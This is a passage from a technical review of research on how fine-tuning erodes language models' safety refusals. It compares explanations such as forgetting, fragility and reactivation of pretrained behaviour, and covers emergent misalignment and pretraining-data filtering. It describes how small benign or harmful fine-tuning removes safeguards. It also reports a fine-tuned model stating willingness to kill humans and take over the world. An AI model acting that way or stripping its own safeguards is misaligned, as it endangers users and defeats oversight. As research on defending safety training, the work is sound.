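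However, the negative data themselves push the model, and this push is strongest on the most aligned models. In the one-number model used earlier for refusals, let p now be the probability of an unsafe answer. Training on an unsafe answer pushes z upward in proportion to 1 − p, so the push is 0.99 when p = 0.01 but only 0.5 when p = 0.5. The model with the lower p therefore changes faster at the start, and the push weakens as unsafe answers become likely. This produces a steep fall followed by a plateau without any pull toward pretraining.

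This simple model can't explain why the more aligned models ended up with worse scores, because its faster learner would catch up with the slower one but never overtake it. A pull toward pretraining doesn't obviously explain the worse scores either, since it should bring both models to about the same place.

Ji and colleagues also reversed the order, training on negative reviews first and positive ones second, and again saw a rebound. This rules out an effect peculiar to positive data. But in both orders, the second dataset trained the model in the direction it moved, so the reversal doesn't separate a pull back toward pretrained behavior from the effect of the second dataset.

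### Model size and pretraining data

Rebound grew stronger with model size across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It also grew stronger with more pretraining in TinyLlama, a small open model, across checkpoints taken after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. In both cases, the score fell faster at first under negative data and more slowly later. Ji and colleagues found the same trend with pretraining data in checkpoints from 0.1 to 1.0 trillion tokens, and saw rebound in a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

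Elasticity and the fragility account both predict the trend with pretraining data. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining makes a model's weights more sensitive to later updates of any kind and can lower performance after instruction tuning. If every update changes a heavily pretrained model more, its safety scores will fall faster under negative data even if it has no tendency to return to its pretrained behavior.

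The trend with size has a similar alternative explanation, which is that larger models may learn more from each example, including each negative one. Measuring how fast the same models learn an unrelated new style would test this. In Cao and colleagues' experiments fine-tuning Qwen3 models on benign data, size had the opposite effect.

### Rebound without a pull toward pretraining

Huang and colleagues offer an explanation of rebound in which pretraining plays no direct part. Each step of ordinary fine-tuning makes the training answers more likely and the model's current answers less likely. In the simplest version of their theory, with only the first word of an answer considered, the refusal probability r changes in proportion to

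r(1 − r) · [−r ΣR² + (1 − r) ΣC² + Σ(R − C)q].

Here q is the distribution of first words in the fine-tuning data, and each sum runs over the possible first words. The last term is the push from the data, which the researchers call the driving force. The first two terms are the rebound force and depend only on how the model currently responds. ΣR² is largest when refusals all begin the same way.

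Suppose r = 0.9 and compliant answers are spread evenly over 100 first words. Suppose also that the data push equally toward refusal and compliance, so the last term is zero. If every refusal begins with the same word, ΣR² = 1 and the bracket is −0.9 + 0.001, or about −0.9. If refusals are spread evenly over ten first words, ΣR² = 0.1 and the bracket is about −0.09. The pressure against refusing is about ten times weaker in the second case, although the model refuses equally often in both.

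The theory therefore predicts that formulaic refusals will be easier to lose. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to refuse with one fixed sentence, ten fixed sentences, ordinary varied refusals, or refusals in ten different styles. Starting from the same level of safety, models with less varied refusals lost their safety behavior faster, both when fine-tuned on harmful data and when fine-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset with no particular connection to safety.

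This may explain why Ji and colleagues' more aligned models ended up with worse scores, since longer training on the same kind of data may have narrowed their answers. It could also explain why the effect works in both directions. After Huang and colleagues made models broadly misaligned by training them on bad advice, a few steps of training on good advice largely reversed the misalignment. Their theory assumes that training examples influence one another in a roughly constant way during fine-tuning, and they didn't measure the two forces directly, so these results support only the direction of its predictions.

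Huang and colleagues also found that their models kept traces of alignment that a simple return to pretraining wouldn't leave. They took versions of Gemma-2-2B whose safety scores had fallen back to the starting level and measured how well these models still predicted the original safety data. In one set of runs, the average log-probability per token was −1.38 for the model before safety training, −1.15 for a model that had received 128 steps of it, and −1.04 for one that had received 1,024. These models all behaved about equally unsafely, but those with more past safety training predicted safe answers better and relearned to give them faster. Huang and colleagues consider this compatible with elasticity, but a pull toward pretraining alone doesn't explain it.

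Some later work nevertheless treats the pull toward the pretrained mode as established. Bach and colleagues argue that training examples with large gradients "preferentially activate the reversion force". But such examples also change the model more by definition, so the benefit of leaving them out could come from either a weaker reversion force or simply smaller updates.

Long training on data that don't push toward harmful behavior is a better test, because any pull toward pretrained behavior should then show up on its own. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) took post-trained models whose pretraining data had included different mixes of text about AI behavior, and continued to train them on benign data meant to improve their abilities. The models generally stayed as aligned as they had been at the end of post-training and did not return to their levels at the end of pretraining. The paper reports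 no evidence of elasticity in this setup. It measured misaligned behavior in general rather than refusals of harmful requests, but a pull that grows with the amount of pretraining data should have affected both.

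## What survives in an eroded model and where it ends up

When fine-tuning erodes a model's safety behavior, the model may lose what it learned in alignment training, or retain it but stop acting on it. The eroded model may behave like the base model or in some other way. The forgetting explanation gives no particular reason to expect a return to the base model's behavior, but the strong form of the reactivation explanation requires one.

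### Recovery with a few refusals

Guo and colleagues took models that had become unsafe after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples and trained them on 10 safety examples, which brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to 0%. For models fine-tuned on 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough. They conclude that benign fine-tuning leaves safety-relevant representations intact and disrupts only their connection to refusals.

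This recovery probably leaves much of the weight change in place. The 25 steps of benign fine-tuning could move each weight by up to about 0.00125, though the actual change was probably smaller. Recovery on ten examples took about ten steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which could move each weight by at most 0.0001, or 8% of the maximum for benign fine-tuning. Recovery also didn't restore lost knowledge. In the two Llama versions with extra safety training, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU was 28% and 33% after the 50 safety examples, compared with 63% and 66% before the benign fine-tuning.

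*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After three restoration steps, the model's losses on individual harmful examples had a correlation of 0.996 with those of the model before fine-tuning. On ordinary instructions, the correlation was only 0.46. Correlation ignores the overall level of the losses, so it would still be 1 if every loss had halved.

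Ten refusals could have taught the models to refuse almost everything. Guo and colleagues tested general ability with multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, but did not check whether the recovered models still gave written answers to harmless requests. In the versions with 10,000 extra refusals, recovery after full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples lowered accuracy on the yes-or-no questions by 10.6 points for Llama and 13.0 for Qwen. Like Zheng and colleagues' experiment with ten refusals, this one lacks a control model that never had safety training.

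Two more findings show why an ASR of 0% on a standard test doesn't prove that a model has fully recovered. Both concern emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove the misbehavior almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in answer length. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless answers. The later training reduced the misbehavior, but some remained when the system prompt resembled the original coding task.

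### Starting the answer with an apology

Guo and colleagues also restored refusals without changing any weights, by starting the model's answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry". This lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 59.6% to 2.1% in the eroded Llama version with 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256. They argue that a fixed phrase adds no safety knowledge, so the knowledge must have survived fine-tuning.

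But base models, which have had no safety training, also continue a refusal once it has begun, as Qi, Panda and colleagues found.

The difference between the two Llama versions is better evidence that something survived. Both came from the same released model and went through the same benign fine-tuning, but the apology prevented 96% of harmful answers in one and only 59% in the other. The larger set of refusals probably left a stronger link between apologizing and refusing.

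### Reading the model layer by layer

A language model refines an internal state, a long list of numbers, from layer to layer. After the last layer, an output matrix turns this state into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same final step to the states after earlier layers, to see which token the model would favor if it stopped there. Guo and colleagues used it at the point where the model is about to begin its answer, and calculated

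margin = highest score of a refusal token − highest score of a compliance token.

In the aligned model, the refusal score rose through the late layers and overtook the compliance score. In the eroded model, the refusal score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal score never overtook it. Guo and colleagues conclude that compliance overrides the refusal signal without erasing it.

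However, a rising refusal score doesn't by itself show that refusal has become more likely, because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. If refusal scores 20 and compliance scores 18, refusal is about 7 times (e²) as likely as compliance. If compliance rises to 23 while refusal stays at 20, compliance is about 20 times (e³) as likely as refusal. Showing that a safety signal survived would require a difference between the eroded model's readouts for harmful and harmless requests.

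Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal states of eight aligned models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied these probes, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions of the models. For each version, they measured the gap between the two groups' scores relative to the spread within each group, and divided this by the aligned model's value. A result of 1 means that the probe separates the groups as well as it did in the aligned model.

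| Where the probe reads | Median separation, refusal weakened | Median separation, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |

Even the Ministral-8B version that answered 91.7% of harmful requests still distinguished them from harmless ones at the end of the request. Just before the answer, its representations of harmful requests had shifted toward those of harmless ones. Some change is normal at this position, because the model computes the first token of its answer there. A probe for an unrelated property, the length of the request, also lost separation there, but its median separation fell only to 0.58 where refusal had weakened.

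The fine-tuned models therefore hadn't lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. But this doesn't show that their safety training survived, because a model might learn that distinction in pretraining. Zheng and colleagues describe task performance as the sum of "task alignment" and "underlying knowledge". In their biography experiment, the knowledge was the part that mattered. But much of what safety training teaches is task alignment, in this case the tendency to refuse requests the model recognizes as harmful.

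Evidence also suggests that eroded models rely on an existing ability to produce harmful answers, rather than one learned in fine-tuning. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* compared ordinary aligned models with versions pruned to remove that ability. After fine-tuning on the benign Dolly dataset, ordinary Llama-3.1-8B had a StrongREJECT score of 0.300, while the pruned version scored 0.036, which is 88% lower. The reduction was 59% for Qwen2.5-14B and 32% for Qwen2.5-32B.

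### Swapping activations at the last layer

To find where compliance takes over, Guo and colleagues copied internal states from the aligned model into the eroded one, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. They measured the effect as

(margin after the swap − eroded margin) / (aligned margin − eroded margin).

If the eroded margin is −4, the aligned margin is 6 and the swap brings the margin to 1, the effect is 5/10, or 50%. The effect grew with depth and reached 96.9% at the last layer, where copying the eroded model's state into the aligned model removed the preference for refusal. Guo and colleagues conclude that the last layer is the dominant cause of the lost refusals, which would match the rise in curvature they found there.

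But a swap at the last layer would restore nearly everything wherever the cause was. Only a normalization step and the output matrix follow that layer, so the swap carries over almost the whole next-token prediction. If fine-tuning had changed only layer 10 of 32, replacing the state after layer 32 would still remove the effects of that change. The missing 3.1% may only reflect changes to the output matrix or the normalization.

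Swaps at earlier layers are more informative, but their smaller effect doesn't prove that the cause is in later layers. Guo and colleagues replaced the state at only one position, so the remaining layers could still use the eroded model's states for the rest of the request.

Cao and colleagues' probes suggest that the change begins well before the last layer. Just before the answer, models with weakened refusals diverged from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, and by the halfway point in five of the eight models. Most of these models were fine-tuned with LoRA on their attention weights, whereas Guo and colleagues trained all the weights, so where the change begins could depend on the training method.

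### What quick relearning can show

Memory researchers call quick relearning "savings". Someone who can no longer recite a poem may relearn it faster than they first learned it. Savings show that some trace of the earlier learning remains, but the trace could be either weakened or intact and blocked.

Suppose a model refuses when s, the strength of what safety training taught, is greater than c, the strength of its tendency to comply.

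| Model | s | c | Increase in s needed to refuse again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1.2 | 1.0 | Already refuses |
| Partly forgotten | 0.9 | 1.0 | Just over 0.1 |
| Suppressed | 1.2 | 1.3 | Just over 0.1 |
| Never safety-trained | 0.0 | 1.0 | Just over 1.0 |

The partly forgotten and suppressed models behave identically and recover equally fast, so quick relearning distinguishes both from a model that never had safety training, but not from each other. Palit and colleagues likewise point out that accuracy at a single point in training can't be used to tell whether a network's knowledge is erased or hidden.

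Guo and colleagues' results don't yet measure savings, because that requires knowing how many examples the models needed the first time. The extra safety training used 256 or 10,000 refusals, but far fewer might have been enough. The image-unlearning experiment allowed the equivalent comparison because it included a control network retrained from scratch, but there is no such control here.

### Three measures of similarity to the base model

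An eroded model may or may not resemble its base model, regardless of what survives inside it. Researchers can measure the resemblance by comparing the two models' weights, outputs or internal representations.

In weight space, we can measure the angle between the change made by fine-tuning and the line from the aligned model back to the base model. With θ_B, θ_A and θ_E for the base, aligned and eroded weights, its cosine is

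(θ_E − θ_A) · (θ_B − θ_A) / (‖θ_E − θ_A‖ ‖θ_B − θ_A‖).

A cosine of 1 means fine-tuning moved the weights straight toward the base model, and 0 means it moved them at a right angle to that direction.

The natural way to compare outputs is to measure the KL divergence between the eroded and base models' next-token probabilities, averaged over many requests. This is evidence that the eroded model has moved back toward the base model only if it is smaller than the divergence between the aligned and base models.

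For internal representations, we can give all three models the same text and compare their states, h. The eroded model's position between the other two is

(h_E − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²,

which is 0 at the base model and 1 at the aligned model. Another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two models arrange many texts relative to one another. If the rows of X and Y are the two models' states for the same texts, after subtracting each column's average, the linear version is

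CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

It is 1 when the arrangements are the same apart from rotation and scale, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

### The weights don't go straight back

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on between 10 and 500 harmful examples and compared the weight changes with the alignment direction. The cosines were all between 0.0005 and 0.0008, so the changes were nearly perpendicular to that direction. Using more harmful data didn't turn them toward the base model. At a cosine of 0.0006, a move of 21 units would cover only about 0.013 units along the line between the base and aligned models.

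They also report an average cosine of 0.0085 for random directions and argue that harmful updates are unusually perpendicular. But two random directions across 7 billion weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, roughly 700 times smaller. They may have calculated the cosines over much smaller sets of weights, which makes this comparison hard to interpret.

Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions of harmful updates overlap with those of alignment more than chance would predict. But their measure ignores the sign of a change, so it gives the same result whether fine-tuning reverses alignment or continues it. The overlap therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning moves a model directly back to its base weights. The model could still return to its base behavior, because different weights can produce the same outputs.

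### Outputs and activations after training on insecure code

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that emergent misalignment is mostly a return to the base model. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the aligned model and the aligned model after fine-tuning on insecure code. For 400 examples from each of nine datasets, he calculated each version's total log-probability for the written answer. He also measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of each version's next-token predictions.

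| Text | Log-probability: base / aligned / fine-tuned | Entropy: base / aligned / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers | −171 / −235 / −165 | 1.48 / 1.14 / 1.25 |
| Implicitly toxic answers | −115 / −187 / −101 | 2.11 / 1.30 / 1.60 |
| Alpaca (harmless) | −95 / −124 / −82 | 1.98 / 1.11 / 1.38 |
| TruthfulQA (harmless) | −43 / −77 / −34 | 2.19 / 1.14 / 1.40 |

The fine-tuned model assigned toxic answers about the same probability as the base model, and far more than the aligned model. But as Giordani notes, the pattern was the same on harmless text, so the resemblance to the base model isn't specific to harm. One possible explanation is that the aligned model assigns low probability to anything not written in its own style, and that fine-tuning on answers from another source weakens this tendency.

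However, the fine-tuned model's entropy was closer to the aligned model's than to the base model's on all nine datasets. On eight of the nine, the fine-tuned model also gave the text a higher probability than the base model did, so it went past the base model. Two models that give one answer a similar probability can still behave differently, because they can distribute the remaining probability very differently.

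Giordani also averaged the models' internal states over the first 64 tokens of each answer set and measured where the fine-tuned model fell on the line between the base and aligned models. It stayed close to the aligned model in the early layers but moved toward the base model from around layer 30. A random change would barely move the model along this line, so the shift is evidence of a partial return to the base model. The shift again appeared on both harmful and harmless text.

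However, a position on one line doesn't measure movement in other directions. Suppose the base model is at (0, 0), the aligned model at (10, 0) and the eroded model at (4, 20). Its position on the line is 0.4, more than halfway back to the base model. Yet the eroded model is about 20 units from the base model, twice as far as the aligned model is.

Direct measurements of output divergence also suggest that any return to the base model is incomplete. *SafeCOMM* (2025) compared three models fine-tuned on telecommunications data with their base models on unsafe requests. The KL divergence was high for the first few tokens, which matter most for refusals, and then fell quickly. The low later values are weak evidence of a return, because Qi, Panda and colleagues found the same pattern in aligned models before any further fine-tuning.

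Safety scores can also make a model look as if it has returned to its original behavior when it hasn't. After Guo and colleagues eroded the Llama version with 10,000 extra refusals, its StrongREJECT safety score fell back almost to the released model's level. But its attack success rate on the 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues' original study was nearly ten times the released model's.

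### Relearning after unlearning

Machine unlearning offers an analogy in which the model's earlier state is known. Unlearning corresponds to alignment and relearning to erosion, so researchers can check whether relearning returns a model's internal representations to where they were before unlearning. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* by making Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, unlearn data in response to 100 successive requests, then briefly retraining it on the same data.

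They measured the distance between representations with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of states varies most. In each layer, they tracked the model's average position in the plane of the original model's two main directions and measured its distance from the original model's position. They then averaged this distance over all layers.

| Learning rate for unlearning | Accuracy on removed data: original / unlearned / relearned | PCA distance from original: unlearned / relearned |
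|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 78.9% / 16.8% / 80.8% | 9.6 / 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 78.9% / 9.1% / 80.0% | 11.5 / 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.9% / 0.05% / 2.1% | 133 / 105 |

Relearning restored both accuracy and the positions of the representations after milder unlearning, but neither after aggressive unlearning. By analogy, an alignment method that changes representations only slightly could leave a short path back to the base model.

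But the relearning data pushed the model directly toward its old behavior, as harmful fine-tuning does and benign fine-tuning doesn't. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues used an unlearning method that changes only selected weights, then retrained the model on unrelated data. Accuracy on the removed material rose only from 27.8% to 31.5%, and the PCA distance fell only from 26.0 to 24.6. This is evidence against a general pull toward the earlier state, at least after that kind of unlearning.

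### Misbehavior beyond the base model

Emergent misalignment is also hard to explain as a simple return to base-model behavior. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, said it was willing to kill humans and wanted to take over the world, although the fine-tuning data contained nothing like this. A base model can produce such statements, but it probably wouldn't often do so in answer to ordinary questions, because most pretraining text is nothing like them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore treats emergent misalignment as a different failure from weakened refusal.

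The intent implied by the training data also affects the result. Giordani recounts that the same insecure code didn't cause broad misalignment when the user's request said it was for legitimate educational purposes. It is unclear why changing only the requests would prevent broad misalignment if training simply released a pretrained mode.

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) offer a geometric explanation for where such training leads. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't confine the misalignment to medicine. Adding enough to eliminate the general misalignment also reduced bad medical advice to less than 5% of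 answers.

They eventually trained a narrowly misaligned model by adding a penalty for KL divergence from the original chat model on non-medical subjects. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. They compared the narrow and general solutions in three setups: two sizes of LoRA and a steering vector, which is a learned vector added to the model's internal state.

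The general solution was more *efficient*. When the researchers rescaled each learned change to a range of sizes, the general solution usually needed a smaller change to reach its lowest loss on the medical data, and that loss was lower than the narrow solution's. It was also more *stable*. They replaced part of each learned change x with noise y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy.

At ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8x + 0.6y. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level and in every setup. When the penalty was removed and training continued, a narrowly misaligned model became generally misaligned again.

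A model that is misaligned everywhere predicts bad medical advice better than one specialized in it, which seems odd. In the discussion below the post, the researchers suggested an explanation they hadn't tested, which is that the narrow model must first detect a medical question, and training penalizes rare failures heavily. Suppose the general model always gives the target token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69. The narrow model gives it 0.8 in nine cases out of ten and 0.001 in the tenth. Its average probability is higher, at 0.72, but so is its average loss, at 0.89. One commenter objected that models are good at recognizing medical questions, so such failures should be rare.

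The general solution also had about twice the KL divergence from the original chat model, even on medical questions. So a smaller change in parameters produced a larger change in outputs, as movement along a sensitive direction would. Turner and colleagues suggest that models learn an efficient representation of misalignment as a broad concept during pretraining. On this view, fine-tuning relies on what the model learned in pretraining but doesn't return the model to its base behavior.

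Efficiency doesn't determine what a model learns first, though. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found broad misalignment after 40 steps of training on insecure code, but stopping at step 8 preserved the coding skill and left the model aligned. Turner and colleagues compared finished solutions, and their comparison can explain why longer training ends in general misalignment even if the model learns the narrow skill first.

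The same reasoning might apply to refusals. A general tendency to start answering immediately could fit a benign dataset with a smaller weight change than a tendency limited to harmless requests. But Turner and colleagues studied bad advice, and an aligned model already answers harmless requests while refusing harmful ones. To test this, researchers would need to fine-tune a model on benign data with and without a penalty that preserves its refusals, then compare the size and stability of the two weight changes.

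## Observations that tell the explanations apart

A single fine-tuning run can fit all four explanations. Suppose training on a hundred ordinary instructions moves an aligned model's weights by 1% of their length, partly along a direction in which small changes strongly affect refusals. The model then answers harmful requests as well as its base version could. Each explanation fits a different fact about this run: the move was short, part of it was along a steep direction, the training data contained no refusals, and the content of the answers came from pretraining.

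Curvature can explain forgetting, since a network that forgets a task after a very small change to its weights must have moved in a direction where that task's loss rises steeply. Proximity can explain why it takes little fine-tuning to reactivate the base model's behavior. If alignment changed the weights only slightly, another slight change may be enough to make the model likely to respond as the base model did.

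The explanations mainly disagree about how a model behaves after its safety training erodes and about how fragile safety is. The strong form of reactivation requires the model to return toward its pretrained behavior, whereas forgetting and fragility require only that it stop refusing. The forgetting account treats refusal as a typical task taught late in training, while papers that argue for fragility often describe safety as unusually easy to lose.

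### What each account predicts

The table takes each account on its own, without help from the others.

| Observation | Proximity | Fragility | Forgetting | Reactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and trained updates of equal length | Equal damage, unless one points toward the base model | Trained updates do far more damage | No prediction | Only trained updates bring back competent harmful answers |
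| Erosion at matched distance | Equal across datasets | Greater where the path is steeper | Greater when the data conflict with refusals | Greater when the data favor compliance |
| A matched control skill | Fades along with safety | Safety fades first | Fades along with safety | Safety fades first if only safety suppresses a pretrained habit |
| Similarity to the base model | Rises in weights and outputs | No prediction | No prediction | Rises in outputs (strong form) |
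| Models that never learned the harmful content | Refusals erode | Refusals erode | Refusals erode | Refusals may erode, but competent harmful answers don't return |
| Recovery speed | Fast | Fast | No prediction | Fast |
| Model size | No prediction | No prediction without measured curvature | Same trend as for other late skills | Faster rebound if larger models had more pretraining data (strong form) |

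Comparing random and fine-tuning updates of equal length separates the effect of distance from the effect of direction. Refusals mostly survive random updates much longer than those from fine-tuning, so distance alone can't explain why fine-tuning removes them.

Comparing different models or datasets at the same distance from the starting model tests what matters besides distance. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) comes close to this test by plotting a safety reward against the KL divergence produced by fine-tuning on Alpaca. The versions of Mistral and Qwen it compared differed in one setting of their safety training. The value that made the reward flattest also preserved it best as the divergence grew, which favors curvature over output distance as an explanation. But distance and direction are hard to vary separately. In the small image network that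 Shenfeld and colleagues studied, the training steps that changed the outputs most also tended to point more directly toward forgetting.

A control skill has to match refusals in both how and how recently the model learned it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers took a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed and restored safe behavior with a small LoRA update. Fine-tuning on 400 benign conversations then raised the StrongREJECT scores of two such models from 0.09 to 0.83 and from 0.08 to 0.91, while the original Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12. How well safe behavior survived fine-tuning therefore depended on how the model had acquired it. The researchers suggest that further fine-tuning overrode the small update, but they did not test this.

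Similarity to the base model is relevant to the dispute over where fine-tuning takes the model. Evidence so far indicates that the model's outputs partly return to those of the base model, but its weights do not. Recovery speed is a poor test because three of the explanations predict fast recovery and the fourth allows it. The remaining two rows, on pretraining data and model size, need more explanation.

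### Models that never learned the harmful content

If fine-tuning restores something that alignment had suppressed, it should have nothing to restore in a model that never learned it. Tests of this prediction need to measure whether the model stops refusing separately from whether it gives competent harmful answers. The geometric accounts predict that a model can stop refusing regardless of its pretraining data, but competent harmful answers also require the relevant knowledge.

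In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied knowledge of biological threats by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to those threats. Their stronger filter searched for a list of technical terms and removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a trained classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that contained those terms. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chosen so that other models couldn't guess the answers from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the weakly filtered one 33.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general abilities.

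Models pretrained on filtered data were fine-tuned on relevant scientific text to teach them the material that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They resisted this far better than unfiltered models with safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier researchers had usually defeated such safeguards within several hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on benign text from Wikipedia, which is a more informative test of reactivation. One of the unfiltered models had gone through circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Its hidden knowledge of biological threats quickly came back, although the new data weren't about that subject. The filtered models' scores didn't change. Benign training can evidently restore suppressed knowledge, but only if the model learned it in pretraining.

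These models had not been instruction-tuned, so they had no refusal behavior to lose. The experiment supports the weak form of reactivation for knowledge, but it does not show how refusals disappear.

### How much relearning does filtering prevent?

Later work on medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, gives a much lower estimate of how long the effect of filtering lasts. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web text, after removing the documents with the most medical content, which held 20% of the tokens. They measured how many tokens of biomedical articles from PubMed each model had to train on before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did.

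The comparison includes three other treatments. Token filtering hides individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. RMU, an unlearning method, pushes a finished model's internal states for medical text toward a random vector. DETER, the paper's own method, interrupts pretraining every 50 steps for one step that makes the model less likely to produce medical text.

| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with DETER |
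|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

*Millions of PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model.*

After document filtering alone, about 100,000 tokens were enough for the largest model, roughly 3,000 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attack. But the two results measure different things. A model can get better at predicting PubMed articles partly by learning their writing style, which wouldn't help it answer difficult factual questions. The unfiltered models in *DETER* were also small and briefly trained, so their performance was easy to match.

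The comparison between unlearning and DETER matters more for the four accounts. Before the attack, unlearning had damaged the largest model's performance on medical questions more than DETER had, but the unlearned model needed 0.15 million tokens to catch up, while the DETER model needed 2.09 million. Filtering had removed most medical documents from the unlearned model's pretraining data, so the attack had less medical knowledge to uncover. A late change can therefore be easy to reverse even when pretraining left little knowledge to recover, so quick reversal isn't by itself a sign of an intact pretrained mode.

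Rathi and Radford (2026) showed in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it barely knows. They trained chat models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse consumer health questions and to answer ordinary Alpaca instructions. On new health questions, the model pretrained with medical tokens removed refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered the ordinary instructions. The model pretrained with document filtering, however, refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions.

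Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model had an easy rule to learn, which was to refuse whenever the words were unfamiliar. They didn't fine-tune the models further to see how long the refusals would last, so nobody has yet compared how refusals erode in models with and without the relevant knowledge.

### Filtering or adding toxic text

Filtering pretraining data protects less against behavior that needs little knowledge, like insulting people or trying to comply with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two instruction-tuned models with 1.7 billion parameters, one of which other researchers had pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned variants of both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, for five passes. On average, the filtered variants resisted the fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered ones, and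 they were much easier to break with examples of compliance in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering pretraining data can prevent a model from acquiring precise knowledge but not propensities, which only require a certain style of response. This fits the geometric prediction that refusals will erode even without harmful pretraining data. However, filters always miss some harmful data, and 3,900 examples may be enough to teach a small model to comply from scratch.

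Given this result, the reactivation account also needs to specify which mode is suppressed. If the mode is a store of harmful answers, filtering harmful text out of the pretraining data should weaken it. If it is a general habit of giving people what they ask for, the filtering leaves it untouched, because most pretraining examples of the habit are harmless. The second version fits the evidence on refusals better, but its predictions are weaker because almost any base model has the habit.

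*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of the training data makes a model less likely to produce such text but also worse at recognizing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues instead added toxic text, to test whether models that know toxic language better are also easier to detoxify. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data.

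A base model pretrained with 10% toxic data was more toxic than one pretrained on clean data, scoring 49.5 compared with 41.4 out of 100 on one set of prompts. After preference training with DPO, it was less toxic than the clean model, scoring 27.5 compared with 38.9. Classifiers could also detect toxicity more accurately from the internal states of a model with toxic pretraining, which may explain why DPO could target it better.

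Li and colleagues did not take the experiment further, but their models could be used to test directly where the scores end up. If further benign training returns models to their pretrained behavior, the score of the model with toxic data should rise from 27.5 toward 49.5 and overtake the clean model's. If fine-tuning only erodes what DPO taught, there is no particular reason to expect the scores to stop at their pretrained levels.

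The nearest existing test is *Alignment Pretraining*, which compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models pretrained on data that differed only in its text about AI systems. Asked to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, the base models chose the misaligned one 45% of the time with ordinary data, 31% with most discussion of AI removed, 51% with added stories of misaligned AI, and 9% with added stories of well-behaved AI. Some of these differences survived identical post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on ordinary data still chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added stories of well-behaved AI.

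Pretraining therefore has a lasting influence. But after post-training, the model pretrained on the most text about misaligned AI was better aligned than the one pretrained on ordinary data. This result and the models' stability under further benign training both count against a general tendency to revert toward pretrained behavior.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety data was introduced during pretraining, then fine-tuned the models on mathematics. Under ordinary sampling, the fine-tuned models were safest when the safety data began after about 20% of pretraining. Under SafeBeam, an alternative decoding method, starting at the beginning was safest. Simple forgetting would suggest that either the most recent or the longest safety training fades last, but the result under ordinary sampling fits neither prediction.

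### What changes with model size

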